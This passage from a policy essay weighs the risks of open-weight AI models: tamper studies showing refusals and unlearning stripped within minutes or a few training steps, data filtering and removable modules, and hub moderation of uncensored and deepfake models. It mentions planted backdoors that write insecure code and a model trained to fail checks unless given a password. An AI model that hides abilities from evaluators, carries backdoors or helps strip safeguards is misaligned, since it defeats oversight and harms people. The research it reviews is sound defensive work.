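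An individual user would have little chance of noticing such a difference. If a model normally writes hackable code in 20% of cases, a relative increase of 19% would raise that to about 24%. Testers would need nearly 1,900 programs for each kind of client to have a good chance of detecting this. With open weights, anyone who can afford the computing time can run such a test, and others can repeat it on exactly the same model. A company can check every program for flaws before using it, whichever model wrote it, without having to determine why the code is insecure. This would also catch some of the insecure code that a planted backdoor produces.

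## Whether test results survive changes to a model

A review of an open model can take weeks, and anyone can change the weights afterwards in minutes. In the Washington Examiner, Burak Oktenli uses this to argue against mandatory testing before release. Once the weights are public, people compress them, fine-tune them and connect them to tools, so a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days. Users might still trust the later versions because the government approved the original.

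Supporters of testing reply that reviewers should remove the safeguards and measure the most dangerous model anyone could make from the weights, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If even that version is too weak to cause serious harm, nearly all the derivatives that other people make will be too. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the gpt-oss tests, think ordinary evaluations have a key flaw because they cover only the released version, and a determined attacker will use a modified one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares worst-case testing to engineering, where builders design for several times the expected load.

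Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the same principle in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which their safety group, Concordia AI, wrote with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-funded group could extract from its weights. They also cite evidence that removing the safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models than in smaller ones, so tests of the released version would become more misleading as models grow.

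### How easily safeguards come off

Developers often add safeguards after a model has learned from its training data. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to undo such a safeguard.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how much work it takes to undo refusal training. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, says the Financial Times' journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. The tool's creator said people had used it to make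 more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He had also removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The test showed that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers would help anyone who could already use a library. The download figures come from the tool's creator. If they are roughly right, the altered models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, so most people who use an uncensored model have not had to remove the refusals themselves.

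In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more systematically by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, trying 40 settings for each combination. They then picked the most harmful tampered model that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied with dangerous requests.

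Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Five were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The most effective of these defences lowered the worst score under tampering by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, so its size did not protect it. Even harmless fine-tuning made the models more willing to answer dangerous requests.

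Unlearning did little better in the experiments by Che and colleagues. They started with a Llama model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. Eight unlearning methods reduced this to between 24% and 32%. Tampering then brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it could barely write fluently. Most of the recovery needed very little training, at 16 steps or fewer with at most 128 examples. (In each step, the training program processes a small batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once.) For six of the methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The methods had evidently hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

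These experiments also support testing altered versions of closed models. In 64 of the 65 models Che and colleagues examined, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five methods that used only prompts. A reviewer who tampers with a closed model can therefore get a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts nobody has thought of yet. The estimate is not a guarantee, because someone may later find a better way to tamper with the model.

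### Defences that failed when others tested them

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues surveyed this work and found that developers often report that their safeguards resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers tested the safeguards, even the best held out for only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. Part of the gap may arise because a step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. But that cannot explain the safeguards that failed within dozens of steps.

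An experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests another cause. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After this attack, a Qwen model scored 0.07 for harmfulness with the defence and 0.56 without it. After a full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82. A researcher who had tried only the weak attack could honestly have reported that the defence worked well. *TamperTest*, a testing program that measures a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, has also revealed failures in existing defences. Reviewers should therefore not accept a developer's claim of tamper resistance until someone else has tried to break the defence.

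Stephen Casper co-wrote the survey and the studies by Che and Hossain, so their findings are not independent of one another. But the thousands of uncensored models online support the same conclusion, and their makers had no stake in the research.

Even a defence that does resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning may be of limited use. Casper and colleagues note that that much may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team can do the tampering for everyone. If a defence raises the cost of tampering from $10 to $1,000, it will stop many individuals, but only until one person pays and uploads the altered model.

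### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning it at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to weapons. Most of them worked at EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute.

Their filter had two stages. They used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dangerous areas of biology. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept the documents that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total. This took almost no computation. The researchers ran the rest through a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to determine which to discard. Running the classifier took less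 than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter left out the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of dangerous biology, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

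The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the dangerous biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, to try to teach them what they had missed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after the initial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models.

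Computing power would not stop an attacker from going further. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get. The documents they used came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which covered only fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Still, a state or a well-funded group could pay that much and then publish the model for others to use.

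Filtering did not help when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting how the model processes dangerous material, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and the summary together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone with the summary, so the results do not show whether a model that never learned virology could use a stack of papers to guide a novice through a long project. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

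Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or obliging from almost any text. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in The Irish Times that a filtered model may be too "naive" to detect misuse. This matters less for an open model, because even if the model detects misuse, a malicious user can remove its refusals.

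### Why filtering failed in gpt-oss

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result when it cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference.

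The gpt-oss result does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter could find. Useful facts tend to appear in many documents. If a fact appears in ten and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all ten is less than one in a thousand. The gpt-oss result means that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is worth little without details of how much it removed and a test of the finished model. Developers rarely give such details. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies have the money for this research but avoid revealing much about their training data.

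In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), of the Swiss university EPFL, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for harmful content. They removed medical documents from the training data and also pushed the model away from medical text at regular intervals during training. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took before the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For a model with a billion weights, it took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

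Two million tokens is a twentyfold improvement, but only about as much text as 16 novels. Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, whose models resisted 300 million tokens. This may be partly because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one after both had caught up on predicting text. A reviewer should therefore measure the ability that would make an attack possible and not rely on how well a model predicts text.

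### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering gives all users, including vaccine researchers who need virology, a model with the same gaps in its knowledge. Training a separate model for each group of users would cost too much for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, which researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

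One method adds a small block of extra weights to each layer of the model for every dangerous subject. Training on virology mainly updates the virology blocks and often leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Most of the model's knowledge of virology therefore ends up in weights that the developer can delete. A company could publish the model without those blocks and let approved laboratories use the complete version on its servers.

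The team tested this on a model with 800 million weights and separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a block removed nearly as much ability as leaving the subject out of training, and the model resisted later fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method also took one training run instead of five. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text, deleting blocks removed more knowledge than filtering did.

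They repeated the experiment with models of up to five billion weights. Compared with unrestricted models of the same size, the larger models lost more knowledge of the forbidden subject than the smaller ones did. But the larger models still had more knowledge of it than the smaller ones, and whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on the total amount it has.

Dario Amodei called modular training one of several "promising methods" for safer open models, according to AE Studio. Anthropic is more cautious, saying it has not used the method in any product and is not sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments was about a sixtieth the size of GLM-5.3, and the team has not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Deleting the blocks also does not stop a user from putting a virology paper in the prompt.

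### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works best when that knowledge is in a small set of documents that most users don't need. This is true of some of biology, since a model can help a student with cell division or a doctor with a prescription without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. Developers of specialised biology models already rely on this separation between dangerous and useful knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The separation is not perfect, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment suppressing medicine also made the model worse at biology.

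Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a mistake in how a program handles memory, a model needs the same understanding of memory that it needs to write good code. To fix the mistake for a programmer, it must also recognise what an attacker could do. A developer could remove manuals on breaking into networks, but a capable model might work out many attacks from the programming it has learned. Removing the programming material as well would make the model useless for one of its most popular uses. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

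The results for the cybersecurity blocks in the modular experiment are only weak evidence that removal could work. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into a computer, and with 800 million weights the model is too small to do much hacking.

A model can also learn hacking without reading about it. GLM-5.3 learned partly by practice, which is easy with software because it quickly becomes clear whether an attack has worked. An attacker could restore lost hacking skills in the same way, whereas restoring virology skills by practice would require a laboratory and a great deal of time. A developer who tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with the safeguards removed may therefore find that the model is dangerous but have no good way to make it less so. The developer can still give defenders early access or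 keep the weights private.

### Which derivatives need a new test

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. If applied strictly to derivatives, this rule would require a new test for almost every model that a freelancer uploads. Whether a new test is needed depends on what the reviewers measured in the original and what the derivative's maker changed. Test results for refusals should no longer count after almost any change, since even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Results for dangerous abilities stay valid longer, provided the reviewers removed the safeguards before testing.

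A checker can usually apply the original model's results on ability tests to a compressed copy, because rounding the weights adds no new knowledge and so should not make the copy more capable. But Casper and colleagues cite research in which compression weakened a model's safety, and Che and colleagues cite a study in which it undid unlearning. If the original passed only because of its refusals or unlearning, someone should test the copy again. Retesting only in those cases would save a lot of work, since compressed copies can make up most of a model's direct derivatives, as they did for IBM's Granite 3.1. A checker can often confirm that a file is only a compressed copy by compressing the original with the same program and comparing the two files.

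A test result can also apply to an uncensored copy if the reviewers tested a version without refusals. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, for example, covered most of what an uncensored copy could do. A test of only the released version provides almost no evidence about an uncensored one.

There is a good case for letting a narrow fine-tune, such as the hobbyist's detective-fiction model, inherit the original model's test result. Five million tokens of detective stories will not teach virology to a model that resisted training on 60 times as much text about dangerous biology. The evidence is best for models whose developers filtered the training data, since those models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless text. If the developer relied on unlearning, even detective stories might bring some knowledge back, so reviewers should undo the unlearning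 before they test the original model.

The two programmers who fine-tune Kimi K3 on software flaws need a new cybersecurity test, but probably not a new biology test. Nobody can predict the result from the type of training alone, since extra training in hacking made little difference to gpt-oss but seems to have helped GLM-5.3 a great deal.

Merges are the hardest to judge because there is little direct evidence. Casper and colleagues cite research in which merging made models less safe, but they note that nobody has tested tamper-resistant safeguards against it. In the modular experiment, the model kept its full ability in virology when Roland and colleagues switched on all four subject blocks, but it got worse at every subject when they combined four ordinary adapters instead. This suggests that skills from different sources can survive being combined, but often do not. If both parents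 are narrow fine-tunes of the same tested model, it seems reasonable to apply that model's test result to the merge. If one parent has an unknown history, the merge needs at least a quick test in each dangerous field.

A model always needs a new test after someone trains it on new dangerous data. As few as 16 training steps restored knowledge that unlearning had hidden, and even a filtered model is known to resist only as much training as researchers have tried. Connecting a model to a new tool can matter as much, even though it doesn't change the weights. A filtered model that failed a biology test on its own might pass it with a search engine, so the original reviewers should test it with one.

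These rules depend on knowing what the derivative's maker did, and someone who trained a model on pathogen research has the most reason to call it a narrow fine-tune. Comparing its weights with the parent's would not show whether that description was true. A checker could instead give every derivative of a highly capable model a short set of questions in each dangerous field and examine any that scored much higher than its parent. This would catch a large gain in knowledge with little work, but it could miss a model trained to fail the questions unless the user included a password.

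## Model hubs as a checkpoint for freelance work

Somebody would have to ask those questions about every derivative, and a model hub is better placed to do it than a government. There are too many freelance creators to license, and many use pseudonyms. But a creator who wants other people to use a model usually uploads it to one of a few hubs. A hub can test a model, add a warning, restrict downloads or delete the page without knowing the creator's real name.

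A hub has even more control over models that run on its own computers. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without installing it. If the company switches off a Space, nobody can use it.

### What Hugging Face forbids

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive's record of the hub's rules, holds a version dated April 2025 that had not changed by late October 2026. Before uploading anything, creators must take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that people could use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face may remove content that breaks the rules and suspend or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists outright bans on any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and the disclosure of other people's private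 information. ConductAtlas records that the policy also bans content designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and that clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

These rules are harder to apply to models than to photographs. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules, but one model can produce an unlimited number of outputs, most of them harmless. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* adds that the potential for harmful outputs grows as models become more capable. Moderators therefore have to judge what the creator designed a model to do, often from little more than its name and description.

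### The dispute over uncensored models

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the AI news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 described in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November its creator, who uses the name Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting conditions. Audnai claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Audnai also offered an "unrestricted" version of the newer Kimi K3.1.

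Other creators' models also stayed up, even when the descriptions mentioned attacks. The account dealignai described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed the model had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

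If the company removed Audnai's model because of its name, creators can easily get around the rule by uploading the same weights under a plainer name. The rule would still help by making attack tools harder for novices to find. But creators who expect to lose a model for labelling it honestly will write vaguer labels, and downloaders and researchers will know less about what is on the hub.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removing tool Heretic, calls the safety training it undoes "censorship". He says that removing it turns a model into "an answering machine" and does not mean that anyone will use the model for harm. Hugging Face's experience partly supports him, because its security team had to switch models in July when closed ones refused to analyse an attack. His argument is convincing for a small model with little knowledge of hacking, but much less so for GLM-5.3,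 which can build working exploits and, without its refusals, will build them for anyone who asks.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks somebody should talk to Hugging Face about it. Determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but Stokel-Walker points out that this is very different from giving everyone finished models. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, calls abliterated models "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against the attacks that worry him.

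In 2024 the researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn". The discovery showed developers how fragile refusals are, but it also gave creators an easy way to get rid of them.

A hub could avoid much of this dispute by judging an uncensored model on the abilities of its parent model instead of on the "uncensored" label. It could allow uncensored versions of weak models. If reviewers had found that a parent was dangerous without its refusals, the hub could refuse to host uncensored versions of it, or offer them only to security teams whose identity it has checked. Audnai asks users to accept conditions, but anyone can do that by clicking a button.

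### Sexual images of real people

Image models show how well a hub enforces a rule that leaves little room for argument. Some adapters are made to produce sexual images of a particular woman without her consent. The content policy forbids such images outright, and it is hard to think of a harmless reason to want such an adapter, whereas many people have harmless reasons to want an uncensored language model.

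*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the largest count of models that imitate real people, identified almost 35,000 of them, mostly on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Almost all of the models (96%) targeted women, who ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one Hugging Face user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics, including several who held office at the time. The file names showed that the user had made them for BigLust, a model used mainly to generate pornography. Transformer had reported on similar adapters a year earlier. Hugging Face had since deleted some or all of the material from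 the users named in that investigation, but most of their accounts still appeared to be open. The company could have found the political adapters by searching file names, so the difficulty of judging models doesn't excuse hosting them.

Spaces are a bigger problem, because using them requires no skill. For *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the European watchdog AI Forensics tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a clothed person. Seven of the nine undressed the person after a single plain request. AI Forensics also used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. According to that review, 3% checked their output for explicit content and none checked users' requests.

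The researchers then published image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of which were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Of all requests, 3.6% involved someone recognisable, such as a celebrity.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. Every request failed, so some users probably reworded theirs and tried again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. If people with sexual requests were more persistent than other users, their requests would be over-represented. Even if the true share were half the estimate, it would still be more than a third.

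The findings drew official attention within days. France's High Commissioner for Children referred them to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review a Space goes through before the public can use it. She also cited press reports that the company had admitted a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

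A hub can, however, find out what a Space can do without watching every user. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, by Bouchaud and Faddoul, describes a program that tests the Space itself. ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) The program sends a Space a picture of a clothed person with a request to undress them. Two pieces of free software then check the result, one for whether the face still matches the original and the other for whether the image is sexual. If both are true, the Space can make fake nudes of whoever is in a user's photograph. The program needs a way to operate Spaces automatically, and 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a toolkit that normally provides one.

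Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the method is not foolproof. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and the software may miss sexualised images of people who are still dressed. It also misses models that produce a celebrity's face without a photograph. But it found several such Spaces in August, so an outside group with few resources could do some of the checking that Hugging Face had not done.

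Most of the Spaces it finds will also be useful for ordinary editing, so deleting them all would be excessive. Hugging Face could instead require their makers to add a filter that blocks explicit results. This works for a Space because its code runs on someone else's computer, so users cannot remove the filter as they could from a downloaded model.

### What each depth of check would cost

Hugging Face held about 3.27 million model repositories at the time of Malspark's scan in November 2026. Suppose an automatic test costs $2 per model and an expert review costs $50,000. Testing every model automatically would cost about $6.5 million, less than a month of Hugging Face's revenue, which Transformer reports had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June. Expert reviews of every model would cost about $164 billion, more than twelve times what Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

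Two dollars doesn't buy a very thorough test. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, $2 pays for 40 minutes on one chip, enough to ask a small model several hundred short questions. A model as large as GLM-5.3 might need eight chips, so $2 would last five minutes.

A hub therefore has to choose which models to check with more than the cheap test. Popularity is a poor guide, because expert reviews of the 2,875 models that account for half of all downloads would cost $144 million and still miss dangerous models that few people use.

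For language models, the parent is a better guide. Reviewing 6,500 uncensored models separately would cost $325 million. If they descend from 100 parents, experts could review each parent once, with its refusals removed, for a total of $5 million. The hub could then accept most uncensored copies of the harmless parents after an automatic test, and spend its remaining money on derivatives of the dangerous parents and on models with no known parent. A freelancer who fine-tunes a small model on detective fiction would pay nothing and might wait a few minutes.

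The parent is a much worse guide for image adapters, because the same harmless parent can support an adapter for watercolours and one for fake nudes of a senator. The hub needs to know whom an adapter depicts and what it is for. Names and descriptions often provide this information, and *Deepfakes on Demand* found its 35,000 models by analysing such data. Creators can hide this information by using code names, but then strangers cannot find the adapter unless someone publishes a separate index.

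Inexpensive automatic tests also create work for moderators. If a test flagged 1% of the roughly 6,500 new repositories each day, moderators would have 65 cases to review. At half an hour per case, that would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people. Flagging 1% of the existing models would add nearly 33,000 cases, enough to keep one moderator busy for more than eight years.

### Where removed models go

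Creators can respond to stricter rules by moving their models to another hub, as Civitai's users did in 2025. That May, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on Discord, downloaded the models before Civitai deleted them and uploaded 5,000 to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there more than a week after 404 Media's report, and a search tool helped people find them.

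This shows that one hub's ban can fail, but the models moved to Hugging Face, another large company's website, which also banned nonconsensual sexual images. If Civitai had shared fingerprints of the files before deleting them, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies automatically and found near-copies by comparing weights.

File-sharing networks are harder to deal with because no company can remove a file that people exchange directly between their own computers. A hub that bans an uncensored GLM-5.3 can reduce casual use, as MacCarthy argued about banned models in general. But the ban will hardly inconvenience a skilled criminal, who can find a copy or strip the safeguards from the original in minutes.

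Casual users cause a much larger share of the harm from fake nudes than of the harm from serious cyberattacks. The people who sent requests to AI Forensics' Spaces were using a free web page, and almost none of their targets were celebrities. Many would presumably give up if they first had to find an adapter on a file-sharing network and install software to run it. Strict enforcement by hubs is therefore likely to reduce fake nudes more than hacking, even though some people would get around a ban on either kind of model.

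A ban on every uncensored model would send many harmless users to riskier sites. A novelist who wants such a model may look for it on a site that scans nothing, where malware like Mir2k's is even more likely to go unnoticed. That risk is another reason to limit bans to derivatives of dangerous parent models.

### Private censors and their owners

A hub that checks everything also decides what millions of people may publish. Hugging Face's terms of service let it remove content at its sole discretion and, according to ConductAtlas, specify no standard or appeal process. The separate content policy does let creators complain and take disputes to a certified outside body. But the policy also lets the company act against material it doesn't list, and ConductAtlas finds no criteria for when the company may do so.

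Such discretion can lead to uneven decisions. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face deleted several models that could make China's president sing but kept similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too. The inconsistency alone does not prove that the company was trying to please the Chinese government, though some people would suspect it because China had blocked Hugging Face.

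At Civitai, the pressure came from payment processors, which are even further removed from the creators. A processor can force a hub to change its rules by threatening to stop handling its payments. The creators have no contract with the processor over their models and nobody there to appeal to. In this case, the pressure led to a ban on material that did serious harm, but it could also be used against lawful models that a bank finds embarrassing.

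Nvidia's pending purchase of Hugging Face adds a conflict of interest. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, though some other reports describe it as finished. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promises that the hub will support models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

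Even if Nvidia keeps these promises, it will earn more when people run more models, so it will have a reason to leave doubtful ones up. It also publishes its own models and has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so competitors may suspect its motives when it takes theirs down. Hugging Face already has a milder version of this conflict, since its business depends on attracting creators. An independent body could detect bias in either direction by reviewing a sample of decisions, including decisions to leave a model up.

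### Fair procedure

Creators need to know the rules before they upload. A ban on models "designed" for attacks is too vague when thousands of models could help with them. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* is somewhat more specific about sexual and extremist material. GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, considers a project in context, including how its maker has configured and marketed it. Hugging Face could consider these factors along with the parent model's test results, and publish short reasons for its decisions. If it had explained why it removed Audnai's model, other creators would know whether the model's name or its abilities broke the rules.

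A creator should also receive notice and a chance to reply, before removal if the danger is not urgent and afterwards if it is. Hugging Face already does something similar when a creator files a valid objection to a copyright complaint. It informs the complainant, who then has 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. A freelancer whose model fails an automatic test deserves a deadline too, especially since a small team of moderators will make mistakes.

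People who report a model need a way to appeal as much as its creators do. Mozilla accepts appeals from both sides on its own services, and other staff may review the decision. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository there opens a public discussion. This is fair to creators, who can see and answer the accusation, but a woman who finds an adapter made to generate nude images of her may not want to announce it publicly. She needs a private channel and a quick decision, and Hassan asks the company in a letter whether such a channel exists.

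Researchers need access because the public cannot judge a hub's enforcement from the models that remain. AI Forensics set up its own Spaces because no collection of real user requests existed. A hub could publish how many models it removes and why, how long removal takes, and how many appeals succeed. It could also let approved researchers study uncensored models withdrawn from public download, so people like Arditi could continue their work. Approval should depend on the research plan rather than on a university post, or the freelance researchers who found many of these weaknesses would lose access to the evidence.

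## What governments require of developers, modifiers and hobbyists

As of December 2026, the law requires very little of most people who publish AI models. No American federal law requires anyone to submit a model for review before publishing it. California and the European Union (EU) have binding rules, but these mainly cover organisations that train very large models. Hobbyists are more likely to be affected by laws about what a model is for, such as British legislation on tools for making images of child abuse.

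### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

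An earlier draft of the order asked for government access up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives objected that this would delay their products. The 30-day period in the final order ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. In a staged release like the one Thinking Machines proposes, the government would therefore see the model before the vetted security teams do.

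The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to set the threshold for a covered model. These tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered model". A threshold based on ability should be a better guide to danger than one based on computing power, but developers cannot check a classified threshold for themselves. Although a company like OpenAI can ask the NSA whether its model is covered, two programmers working under a pseudonym probably won't.

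The order does not mention open models. It does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit to develop, publish or distribute a model, so a developer who ignores the framework breaks no law. But it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. This is close to what Howard wanted in 2023, when he argued for regulating the use of models rather than their development.

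Large companies may still feel they have little choice but to undergo the review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that some industry representatives consider releasing a model without it risky. The government had just shown that it could take stronger action by forcing Anthropic to suspend access to its strongest models in June. Such pressure works on a company with offices and customers, but hardly at all on someone who releases models from an anonymous account.

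### Why the White House left open models out

On 4 August White House officials described the finished framework to AI companies in a private meeting. People familiar with the matter said it covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, so American open-weight models are exempt, as are Chinese ones. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exclusion applies "at least for now", and Xinhua reports that open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

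The White House did not explain the exclusion, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons, one of which is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewing them would be fairly pointless. That is a good reason not to spend 30 days testing refusals, but it would still be useful to measure what the model can do without safeguards, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

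Tech Brew thinks the more likely reason for the exemption is that the government wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with China's. Agence France-Presse gives a similar explanation in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. This fits officials' public statements. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said he wants people around the world to prefer American open models. However, the exemption also lets a company avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which is the one kind of release it cannot take back. Companies have only a weak incentive to publish weights for this reason while review is voluntary, but the incentive would be strong if Congress made review compulsory and kept the exemption.

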